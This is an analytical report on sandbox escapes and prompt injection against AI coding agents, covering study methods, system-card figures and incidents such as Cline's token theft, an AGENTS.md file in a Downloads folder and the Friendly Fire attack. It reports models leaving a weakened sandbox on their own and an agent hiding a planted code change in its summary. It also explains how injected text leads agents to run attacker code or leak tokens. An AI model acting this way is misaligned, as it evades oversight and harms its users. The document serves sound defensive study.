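Cohen's usage makes sense from the developer's point of view, because the sandbox was supposed to keep the agent from running commands on the host, and one ran there anyway. But the word can mislead someone fixing the flaw, because it suggests that the attacker broke through the sandbox itself.

Cursor also had two flaws in which the sandbox itself failed. Cato AI Labs found both and named them DuneSlide, and Cursor fixed them in version 3.0. In one, the agent could choose the folder in which a command ran, and the sandbox let the command write there, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026). An agent could therefore gain write access to a sensitive folder by choosing to run a command in it. Fogel says an earlier flaw in Codex CLI came from the same mistake.

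The other DuneSlide flaw was that Cursor's check on where a file would end up failed open, as CrewAI's Code Interpreter did. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) explains that when Cursor could not work out the real location, it used the original path and wrote the file without approval.

Cursor could fix the DuneSlide flaws by correcting its rules about where the agent may write. The handoff flaws are much harder to fix this way, because the rules would have to cover every file that an extension, Git or the editor might run. Changing the program that runs the file is usually more reliable. The Codex flaw with `git show` belongs to neither group, because Codex ran that command outside the sandbox from the start.

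### What the attacker needs first

Pillar's attacks generally start with text that the agent reads and the model follows. Fogel demonstrated this with instructions planted in documentation that a user had asked Codex to consult. For the Docker, Python and hook findings and both Antigravity flaws, the researchers gave the agent its instructions directly. They say a README or code comment would also work, but do not report how often it would. Cohen's account of the Git configuration flaw describes the script that set up the attack but not how the agent came to run it.

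Kalendarov and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker's code is already running in the sandbox. This is a fair way to test a sandbox, which should contain whatever runs inside it, but like Pillar's tests with direct instructions, it doesn't measure how likely an attack is to get that far.

Attackers can exploit two of the flaws even if the model ignores every planted instruction. According to NVD, a malicious project could already contain the hook file that Cursor trusted, and the command would then run as soon as the agent finished any turn. One of the Gemini CLI flaws on Windows only requires a developer to start the tool in a malicious project folder with the sandbox on.

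## The 17% defence rate against sandbox escape: what was measured

Pillar and Cymulate found gaps in agents' sandboxes, but mostly didn't measure how often a model would follow the planted text that starts an attack. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) does report a defence rate against sandbox escape, which averaged only 17% for the agent framework OpenClaw. This is the share of requests to reach files outside a certain folder that a model declined or a filter stopped, and it probably comes from just 18 results. The test had no enforced sandbox, so the 17% doesn't show that five out of six attempts to break out of one succeed.

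### How the test worked

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that runs on the user's computer, where its agents can read and change files and run shell commands. It works with models from many companies. Shan and colleagues chose it because it has little security of its own, so the outcome of an attack depends mainly on the model.

The researchers wrote 47 attack scenarios in six groups. Some hide a harmful command in an encoding. Others are attempts to leave the sandbox, misuse trusted tools such as Git, exhaust the computer's resources or gain extra privileges. One is an indirect prompt injection. They ran the scenarios on a Mac with six models and allowed up to three conversational turns each, because an agent that refuses at first may comply later.

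The researchers ran each scenario in a baseline mode, with OpenClaw alone, and in a defended mode, with an added layer that inspected each tool call before it took effect. This layer let through commands on an allowlist, looked for disguised intent, compared the call with patterns of risky behaviour and checked whether it reached outside the sandbox folder. It then allowed the call, refused it or waited for a person to approve it, refusing if nobody answered. The researchers used the strict setting, which required approval for anything of medium risk or higher.

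The defence rate is the percentage of scenarios that were blocked, whether by the model or by the added layer. In the baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 39 of the 47 scenarios, a rate of 83.0%.

| Model | Blocked in baseline (of 47) | Baseline rate | Extra blocks with the layer | Rate with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 83.0% | 4 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 | 68.1% | 2 | 72.3% |
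| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 | 48.9% | 8 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 | 27.7% | 2 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 23.4% | 1 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 17.0% | 1 | 19.1% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the added layer. Across six models and 47 scenarios, 126 of 282 attacks (44.7%) were blocked without the layer. The layer blocked 18 of the 156 attacks that had got through, which raised the average block rate to 51.1%. Eight of those 18 blocks were with GPT 5.3 Codex.

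Even this gain is uncertain. Shan and colleagues calculate the defended rate by adding the new blocks to the baseline, so it can never be lower than the baseline. They do not say whether they counted only the calls that the layer itself stopped. If they did not, they may have credited the layer when a model happened to refuse something in the defended run that it had done in the baseline run. They also report no repeated runs, which would have shown how much the models' answers vary by chance.

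The results don't show how well people would use the approval step. Shan and colleagues list a trial with human operators as future work, so a call that the layer held for approval presumably counted as blocked, even though a real user might have approved it.

The paper puts the number of detection rules in the layer at 35 in the introduction and the account of the experiments, but at more than 55 in the section on the layer's design. The experiments probably used 35. The layer stopped only one of the 39 attacks that DeepSeek V3.2 let through, which is odd because the published examples of its rules cover administrator commands, login keys and scheduled tasks, all of which appear in the scenarios. The researchers mention gaps in the patterns and difficulty with encoded commands, but these don't seem enough to explain the result.

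### Three blocks out of 18

The 17% is the average defence rate across the six models for the sandbox escape category. The paper lists seven scenarios in this category, including a network scan and a file transfer to another machine, but its analysis of the results covers only three. The percentages fit only three scenarios, because the best rate was 33%, or one attack blocked out of three, and the nearest possible rates with seven are 29% and 43%.

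Testing six models on three scenarios gives 18 results. Three blocks out of 18 is 16.7%, and no other count rounds to 17%. No model blocked more than one scenario, so three models must have blocked one each and the other three none. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the whole suite, was one of the three that blocked a scenario.

If one of the 18 results had been different, the average would have moved by more than five percentage points. The results aren't a random sample of possible escape attempts, but even if they were, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 6% to 39%. The data support the conclusion that models rarely refused these requests, but not a figure as exact as 17%.

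It isn't clear which mode the figure describes. The abstract presents it as a measure of OpenClaw's own resilience, which suggests the baseline, but the introduction calls it an average "across all configurations". If it combines both modes, it represents six blocks in 36 results. The baseline seems more likely because one of the layer's rules recognises file paths that lead outside the folder, so a working layer should have stopped at least one of the three scenarios for every model, giving an average of 33% or more. But the researchers partly credit the layer's rules for the higher rates in other categories, which suggests that those averages include the defended runs.

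Shan and colleagues call sandbox escape the most critical vulnerability. Its defence rate averaged 17%, the same as another category's, while a third category averaged 8%. Credential theft and data exfiltration (sending stolen data out) had the highest average, at 61%.

DeepSeek V3.2 also has a defence rate of 17.0%, because it blocked eight of all 47 scenarios. This matches the sandbox escape rate only by coincidence. The average for the whole suite was 44.7% in the baseline.

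At least one later paper confuses the 17% defence rate against sandbox escape with the overall average. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) gives 17% as the average defence rate across the 47 scenarios. It also repeats the figure of more than 55 rules. Treating 17% as the overall average makes OpenClaw look much worse than it did in the test and hides the large difference between models. OpenClaw's baseline defence rate with Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly five times its rate with DeepSeek V3.2.

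### A folder without a barrier

The "sandbox" was a folder the agent was supposed to work in. In the baseline, the test software logged the agent's attempts to reach paths outside the folder with shell commands but did not block them, because the researchers wanted to observe the agent's natural behaviour. To protect their own computer, they simulated some of the riskier operations, for example by intercepting network requests and redirecting files that the agent tried to write to system folders.

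All three escape scenarios involve reading a file. In one, the path moves up out of the folder one level at a time, and in another, it points directly to a system log. In the third, the agent creates a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) inside the folder and uses it to read something outside. None of them leaves a program on the host or runs one that an attacker wrote.

The only sandbox prompt that Shan and colleagues print in full is a direct request from the user, with no planted text to mislead the agent. The requested file is a list of network names that any account on a Mac can normally read, and a developer might want to see it while fixing a connection problem. They say that most models treated the sandbox requests as legitimate file access. That seems reasonable, particularly as the paper doesn't mention telling the models that they had to stay inside the folder.

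The researchers still rightly conclude that organisations should add a container or virtual machine rather than rely on a folder convention. An enforced sandbox such as Apple's Seatbelt doesn't depend on a model judging whether a request looks harmful, which matters here because these requests look harmless.

The defence rate is therefore weak evidence of how well enforced sandboxes work. If the operating system blocked the access, an agent could be safe even though its model accepted all three requests. Refusing them would not necessarily protect an agent from the attack on Cursor's hooks, in which the agent only wrote a file inside its permitted folder.

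The study also excluded software flaws in the agent itself and attacks that get past the operating system's own controls. Most of the flaws in agent frameworks and coding tools are in the agent's own software, including CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw. According to Zheng and colleagues, earlier versions of OpenClaw did not require a login for requests from the same computer, and an attacker who got a user to click a link could take control of it and run code on the host. AutoGen Studio and Paperclip also trusted local requests too much. A better defence rate would not have protected OpenClaw's users from this flaw, because the attack began with a user's click.

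Elad Meged of Novee Security, which develops automated attack testing, found similar problems in the software around Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models. He says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism and that the vulnerabilities lay in how that software determined what to trust.

Only one of the 47 scenarios is an indirect injection like the attacks on Copilot and Cursor. The user asks for a summary of a file that contains instructions to send private settings to an outside server. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max refused the instructions in both modes. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 followed them in both modes, even with the added layer, and GPT 5.3 Codex gave mixed results. This result is more relevant to prompt injection than the 17% defence rate, but it comes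 from a single scenario, and newer models have replaced several of the six tested.

### The same agent in a different test

A second study shows how much such rates depend on the choice of attacks. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five products based on it with 205 attack cases in 13 categories. It reports the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, so here a lower number is better. The overall rate ranged from 16.02% for MaxClaw to 54.85% for QClaw, and was 19.42% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini.

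Both teams tested OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5. Shan and colleagues found that it failed to block 34 of 47 attacks (72%), while Wang and colleagues found that 50 of 205 attacks succeeded (24%). The model and framework were nominally the same, so the difference must come mostly from the attacks, the settings or how each team counted. Wang and colleagues counted successful attacks, whereas Shan and colleagues counted blocked ones, so the 72% may include attacks that were not blocked but still failed.

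Both studies share a weakness in that they include requests that are harmless in many situations. Of the 50 successful attacks on OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, 26 were in the reconnaissance and discovery categories, which include tasks such as listing network connections, something administrators do all the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such commands have both ordinary and hostile uses, and they correctly argue that an attacker needs the information for later steps. But an agent that refused every such request would be of little use to an administrator.

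Wang and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5 in KimiClaw, a product that the model's developer, Moonshot AI, built on OpenClaw. In KimiClaw, 84 attacks succeeded, compared with 50 in OpenClaw. The difference was greatest for lateral movement, in which an attacker goes from one computer to others on the same network. Eight of the 12 lateral movement attacks succeeded in KimiClaw and only one in OpenClaw. But KimiClaw blocked all 15 attempts at data exfiltration, while OpenClaw let three through.

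The researchers attribute the difference to the framework, including its tools and its ability to carry out many steps in a row. This is plausible, though Moonshot AI may also give the model different instructions in its own product. The six products are harder to compare because several used different models. QClaw had the highest attack success rate and ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so the result doesn't show how much of the risk came from QClaw and how much from the model.

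Wang and colleagues also tested reading files outside the workspace through path traversal and through a symbolic link, and both worked against OpenClaw. They classify these cases as discovery rather than sandbox escape, and blame OpenClaw's file tools for not checking where a path leads. This explanation is more useful than a defence rate because it identifies something a programmer can fix. Microsoft added such a check to Semantic Kernel's file transfer functions, and it works whether or not the model recognises an attack.

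### Planted instructions and false data

Most attacks in the two OpenClaw studies are harmful requests made directly to the agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can only plant text in something the agent reads. It compares planted instructions, as in the attacks on Copilot and Cursor, with planted false data that the model mistakes for reliable information from its own tools.

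Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to read a bug report on GitHub and apply the fix recommended by the project's maintainer. The agent should ignore suggestions from strangers. But if an attacker can get the agent to attribute a comment containing a malicious command to the maintainer, the agent runs the command as part of the task the developer gave it. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this attack on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged their reports.

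The researchers measured both kinds of attack with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated email, Slack, cloud storage, banking and travel services. They tested GPT-5.2 on the benchmark's 935 attacks with planted instructions and on 108 new attacks with false data. About two of the attacks with planted instructions succeeded (0.2%), compared with 53 of those with false data (49.1%).

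Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to recent models' training, which taught the models to distinguish a user's instructions from the content they read, but not to distinguish trustworthy parts of that content from the rest. For example, GitHub supplies the name of a comment's author and anyone can write the comment itself, but the model receives both in the same stream of text.

Defences against planted instructions gave little protection. A prompt-injection filter detected 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 false-data attacks. One defence stopped all 108 false-data attacks by tracking where each piece of data came from and strictly limiting its use, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

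The comparison has limits. The 935 instruction attacks came from an existing public benchmark, so model developers have had time to prepare for attacks like them, while the researchers wrote the 108 false-data attacks for this study. The rates also come from tests on simulated office tools. The demonstrations on coding agents show that false data can lead to code execution there, but the researchers give no success rate for them, so the results do not show that half of such attacks on coding agents succeed.

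### Injection results in system cards

Companies also publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives a rate of 0.2% for a single attempt and says the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, other tools and graphical interfaces. The 2.0% covers all these scenarios together, so it isn't a rate for coding agents. thespacelab.tv is a minor site, but its report agrees with The Decoder's where they overlap.

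An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3%. The published figure is somewhat lower, perhaps because of rounding or because repeated attempts on the same scenario tend to fail together. An attacker who plants text in a popular project may get far more than 15 attempts, since each agent that reads it adds another.

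The Decoder reports that without additional safeguards, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded when it was used as a browser agent, compared with 0.93% for the smaller model Sonnet 5. When Anthropic turned on software that scans incoming text and blocks dangerous actions, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

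Resistance to injection and refusal of harmful requests need separate tests, as results for the next Opus model illustrate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. But in agentic tests without Anthropic's product safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Shan and colleagues' scenarios consist mostly of direct requests, so Opus 5.5 could score worse than an older model on their suite and still be harder for an outsider to hijack.

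The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find successful injections and used to train GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injection, but this ratio doesn't show how often either model failed. In the comparison reported by thespacelab.tv, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. Both results may be accurate, because the tests used different attacks and only the second measured indirect injection.

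Anthropic has also tested whether models leave a sandbox on their own. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Because the tests used a weakened sandbox and involved no attacker, these rates don't show how often planted text would lead to an escape from a normal sandbox.

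Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes another Anthropic test, in which models tried to leave the sandbox less often when they had explicit rules about its limits. The models in Shan and colleagues' test might also have refused more often if they had been told the folder was a boundary.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

An average of these results would have no clear meaning as an estimate of how often attacks on agents succeed, because the tests count different things.

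| Test | Source of the harmful instruction or data | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, sandbox category | A direct request, in the printed example | Scenarios blocked | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | Mostly direct requests | Attacks that succeeded | 19.42% |
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Planted instructions | Attacks that succeeded | 0.2% |
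| Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Planted false data | Attacks that succeeded | 49.1% |
| Gray Swan test of Opus 5, in The Decoder | Planted instructions | Cases with a success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox, in Help Net Security | None, since the model acts on its own | Scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 used something outside | 3.1% |

The other 83% of requests were not blocked, and most of those were ordinary-looking attempts to read a file. That 83% isn't comparable to the 0.2% of planted instructions that made GPT-5.2 do something its user hadn't asked for.

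Even tests that count the same thing can rank models differently. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% over several turns. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Cisco sells AI security products, but its finding is a reason to be cautious about any test with a fixed number of turns, including Shan and colleagues' test, which allowed three.

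The choice of attacks matters just as much. PromptArmor, another security vendor, claims on the page for its *FrontierBreach* benchmark that the benchmark is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in more indirect injection scenarios than human testers did. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is hard to mislead or that the attackers in the test weren't very good.

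## Planted instructions on real machines and in code under security review

By late October 2026, planted text appeared to have steered an agent on a real system at least twice. In one case, somebody stole the release credentials for the coding agent Cline. The other happened on the computer of a security company's customer. But CISA knew of no attacks on the flaws in Semantic Kernel, MS-Agent, Copilot and Cursor when it assessed them, and attackers who exploited Langflow did not need to mislead a model.

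The strongest evidence for such cases comes from exploitation, where an attacker has used a weakness against people who had not agreed to a test. Sometimes investigators find a hostile file in use, on a real computer or among attackers' own material, but no evidence that it did any harm. Many other attacks are known only from researchers' demonstrations.

### Cline: from a bug report to an unauthorised release

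Developers can use Cline as an editor extension or install its command-line version from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On February 17, 2026, an unknown person published version 2.3.0 of the npm package without Cline's permission. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw, the agent framework from the defence rate study.

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, traces the problem to an agent that the maintainers set up on December 21, 2025, to sort incoming GitHub issues. The agent used Claude and ran as an automated job on GitHub's servers. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the job copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Because Claude could run shell commands, an attacker could write instructions in a title and have Claude run code on the temporary machine that GitHub assigned to the job.

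The job had few permissions and could not change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache, a store of downloaded files that jobs can reuse, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who replaced files in the cache could run code in the publishing job, which held the tokens for releasing new versions. *Clinejection*, a post by the security researcher Adnan Khan on his blog adnanthekhan, explains that the tokens for nightly versions could also publish ordinary releases.

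The maintainers had made two design mistakes. They gave a shell to an agent that read text from strangers, which Rizwan calls "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". They also let a job that anyone could influence share files with a job that held release credentials. The coding tools that Pillar Security and Cymulate examined had a similar weakness, in which a trusted program ran files that a restricted agent had written.

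Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and tried several times to reach Cline before he published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It then replaced its release tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. On February 10, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied that it had revoked every token. Six days later, somebody used the exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0.

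Cline's account shows that the release was unauthorised and that the exposed token made it possible. It is less certain that the theft began with an issue title. Rizwan describes only what an attacker could have done with the agent. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between January 31 and February 3. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it. He had tested the attack only on a copy of the repository, according to his statement, reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

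*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an incident report published two days after the release, concludes that the thief injected a prompt through issue titles and dates the theft to January 27. If that date is right, Khan's decision to publish did not cause the theft, and Cline could probably have prevented it by acting on his report within three weeks. According to the incident report, the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration better than a malicious campaign. The case still counts as exploitation because the people who installed the package had not agreed to a demonstration.

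Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, because automated systems also download packages and some people download them more than once. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline's editor extensions, which the company says have been installed 5 million times, were unaffected because Cline had properly replaced their tokens.

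Rizwan is right that the package contained no malicious code, since Cline's own program was identical to the previous version. His claim that OpenClaw poses no security risk is generous, because these developers had not chosen to install an agent with so few protections. Whoever held the token could just as easily have added malware.

Cline has removed the issue-sorting agent and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell. Cline's publishing jobs no longer use the cache, and npm releases no longer depend on a long-lived token that someone could steal and use weeks later.

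### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents on companies' computers. On October 22, 2026, it reported that this software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Forever Security researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traces the installation instruction to a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder.

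An AGENTS.md file is a README for coding agents. Mintlify's *What is AGENTS.md?* lists typical contents such as build and test commands, code style and security requirements. With the file in place, developers don't have to repeat this information in every session. The file works only if agents follow it, so they treat it as trusted context. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes this trust as a deliberate design choice. Codex reads these files before it starts any work.

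This trust makes sense in a project folder, where the team writes the file and can review changes to it. The Downloads folder is different because a web page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tested this with a demonstration page built by Forever. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking by default, although they show a notification, while Brave asked first. Operating systems make users approve a downloaded program before it runs, but they do not apply this check to text files.

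The attack works only if someone then starts an agent in the Downloads folder. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. As a safeguard, Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*.

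The design is flawed because this trust covers the whole folder, including files added later. Cursor made a similar mistake in 2025, when a developer's approval of an MCP server still applied after someone had replaced the server's command.

Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser downloaded it from a website. They have shown this is possible, but another program or a person could have put the file there.

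The file counts as an attack found in use, because the planted text worked on a real machine: the customer's agent followed it and tried to install the package before other software intervened. The main weakness of the evidence is that the account comes only from the company whose product stopped the attack. Other security companies had already documented the package as malicious, and npm has since removed it.

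How much damage the package would have done is also unclear. David notes that the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows systems, but his description of the planted file includes a feature found only on Macs. If both details are right, the attacker may have been careless or still experimenting.

### How often the planted instructions worked

Weizman and Samet tested the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine. They ran the real package once and otherwise used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. When they started Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package. Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again in later Codex sessions in any project.

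The researchers wrote an instruction file for Claude Code to test whether other agents had the same weakness. Claude was much harder to mislead, and the attack that worked had a different aim. The file presented a settings change as part of a company's normal network setup. The change sent Claude Code's requests, each carrying the user's login token, to a server that the researchers controlled.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
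|---|---|---|
| Author of the planted file | Unknown attacker | Forever's researchers |
| Immediate aim | Install a package | Capture the user's login token |
| Agent followed the instructions | Over 90% of attempts | About 50% of attempts |
| Attacker's code ran in the same session | Over 90% of attempts | About a fifth of tests |

The researchers used a captured token to take over the account without running code on the user's computer. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, their server could pose as the model and send it commands to run. Code ran in the original session only when Claude Code also started a helper agent, which connected through the researchers' server immediately.

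The rates of 90% and 50% therefore measure different things. The comparable rates, for code execution within one session, are over 90% and about 20%, but even they aren't a fair ranking of the two products because each was tested with a different file.

All these figures come from Forever's own tests. Help Net Security gives the percentages but not the number of attempts, the models behind the agents or a reply from either vendor. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. If Codex had run the program in 19 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 76% to 99%. With 190 of 200, it would be about 91% to 97%. Either result would show that the attack is reliable enough to worry about, but we could learn little about Claude Code from a 50% rate over a handful of attempts.

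Forever also has data on how many people might be exposed. About half of its customers run a coding agent in a Downloads folder, and about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code had started more than 1,300 times from customers' Downloads folders. The customers appear to be companies, so a company might count toward the half if just one employee ran an agent there once. The share of individual developers who do so is probably much smaller.

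Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. That seems too generous to the companies, since a coding agent could ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, or ask again when a new one appears in a folder the user has already trusted. Neither change would affect ordinary projects much.

In an earlier, related attack, NVIDIA's red team built a malicious software library that wrote its own AGENTS.md file. The file made Codex add a five-minute delay to a program and conceal the change in its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk, since a developer who installs a malicious library is already running the attacker's code. That is reasonable for a malicious library, but it doesn't apply to the Downloads folder, where the attacker starts with only a text file.

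### Other traces of real use

Attackers also plant files that a coding tool's editor acts on directly. Google Cloud describes a configuration file for Cursor that came in a folder posing as a coding challenge. Opening the folder in an editor would download and run an attacker's program. Security engines did not detect the file for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a hacking group it tracks.

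This is good evidence that attackers target people who use coding tools, but not that they used prompt injection, because the editor processes the file whether or not a model reads it. The attacker only had to persuade a developer to open a folder, and a coding challenge is a plausible pretext.

Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes another investigation, in which researchers examined 8,265 text files that websites publish for AI models to read. Of these, 120 pointed to software packages or internet domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and supplied harmless packages, which reached real companies and contacted the researchers' server when a computer ran them.

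The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which program started each installation showed that the agents involved included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. None of the three companies behind them responded to requests for comment.

These sites had published names that anyone could claim, and the researchers injected nothing into them. The result still shows that agents inside large companies will install a stranger's package because a web page mentions it. It is closer to real conditions than any laboratory test of planted text, but the installation rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing.

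### Friendly Fire: an attack on agents that check code

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack it calls Friendly Fire. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that an agent looking for security problems in somebody else's code could end up running an attacker's program. Nobody has reported the attack being used outside their tests.

The attack uses a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, with a malicious program and some documentation added. The attacker's text is in that documentation, which presents the program as a normal part of checking the project. A user then asks Claude Code or Codex to test the library's security. The agent reads the documentation, examines the program, wrongly decides that it is safe and runs it.

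Both agents had their standard configuration, apart from an optional mode that lets them work with fewer interruptions (auto-mode at Anthropic, auto-review at OpenAI). In this mode, an AI classifier judges each command, lets the agent run those it classifies as safe, and asks the user about the rest. The attack therefore had to get past both the agent's model and the classifier. It exploited the same fault in both, since each relied on a judgement about text and files that the attacker had written.

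| Agent | Versions tested | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in auto-mode | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Codex, in auto-review | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 |

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the added files did not belong to the official library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but each ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injection, neither detected it.

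The institute gives no success rates, saying only that it repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success" and that the agents' behaviour may vary between runs. The results show that the attack can work on all four models, but not how often. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so it is unclear how well the same text would work now. Other researchers can check, because the institute has published its test files with the harmful part of the program removed.

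The agents do stop some such attacks. The maintainer of another project, the testing tool jqwik, had planted an instruction telling agents to delete code, and Claude Code recognised and refused it. That instruction was blunt, whereas the Friendly Fire documentation resembles the instructions that many legitimate projects give contributors.

Friendly Fire falls outside both companies' programmes for reporting security flaws. The institute contacted them anyway and offered to help them reproduce the attack, but reports no reply. According to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), there is no patch to wait for, and the listed versions are only the ones the researchers tested. A developer can't assume that a later version is safe.

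Claude Code's warning about untrusted folders does not help against instructions planted in ordinary documentation. AI Now notes that the warning covers configuration files, for which Anthropic had issued three patches in six months, but not files such as READMEs. Asking for confirmation before an agent reads each README would be impractical.

eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a similar demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in June 2026. Claude Code followed routine setup steps in a repository with no obviously malicious content, and in doing so fetched and ran a program that gave the researchers remote control of the computer. Setting up a project and reviewing its security are different tasks, but in both the agent has a legitimate reason to do what the project's documentation recommends.

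### Why a security review is hard to protect

An agent that books hotels can ignore an instruction on a web page to run a program, because its task doesn't require running one. But an agent reviewing code for security has to read everything in the project, including whatever an attacker put there. Filtering out suspicious text first would remove the evidence the agent is supposed to find.

The agent often needs to run the project's code as well. Some faults appear only when a program runs, and a reviewer who suspects a flaw usually wants to confirm it with a test. Projects come with test scripts and documentation that explains how to use them, so an instruction to run a script is normal, and an allowlist that blocked it would prevent much of the review. Whether a script is safe depends on what it does, which is part of what the user asked the agent to find out.

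Reviewing a large library may take hundreds of commands, and a user who must approve each one can't leave the agent to work alone. A user without security training might also approve the malicious program because it looks like a testing tool.

Some development teams automatically update the libraries they use, and a cautious team might have an agent inspect every update for tampering. AI Now points out that this inspection would trigger an attack like Friendly Fire. The attacker's program is not connected to the rest of the library, so a team that installed the update without inspecting it might never run that program.

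The institute concludes that vendors cannot fix the problem in the model, because language models are inherently susceptible to prompt injection. Its experiment succeeded against four models from two companies, which shows that their safeguards were inadequate in mid-2026, but it can't show that every future model will fail. This limit hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the model today.

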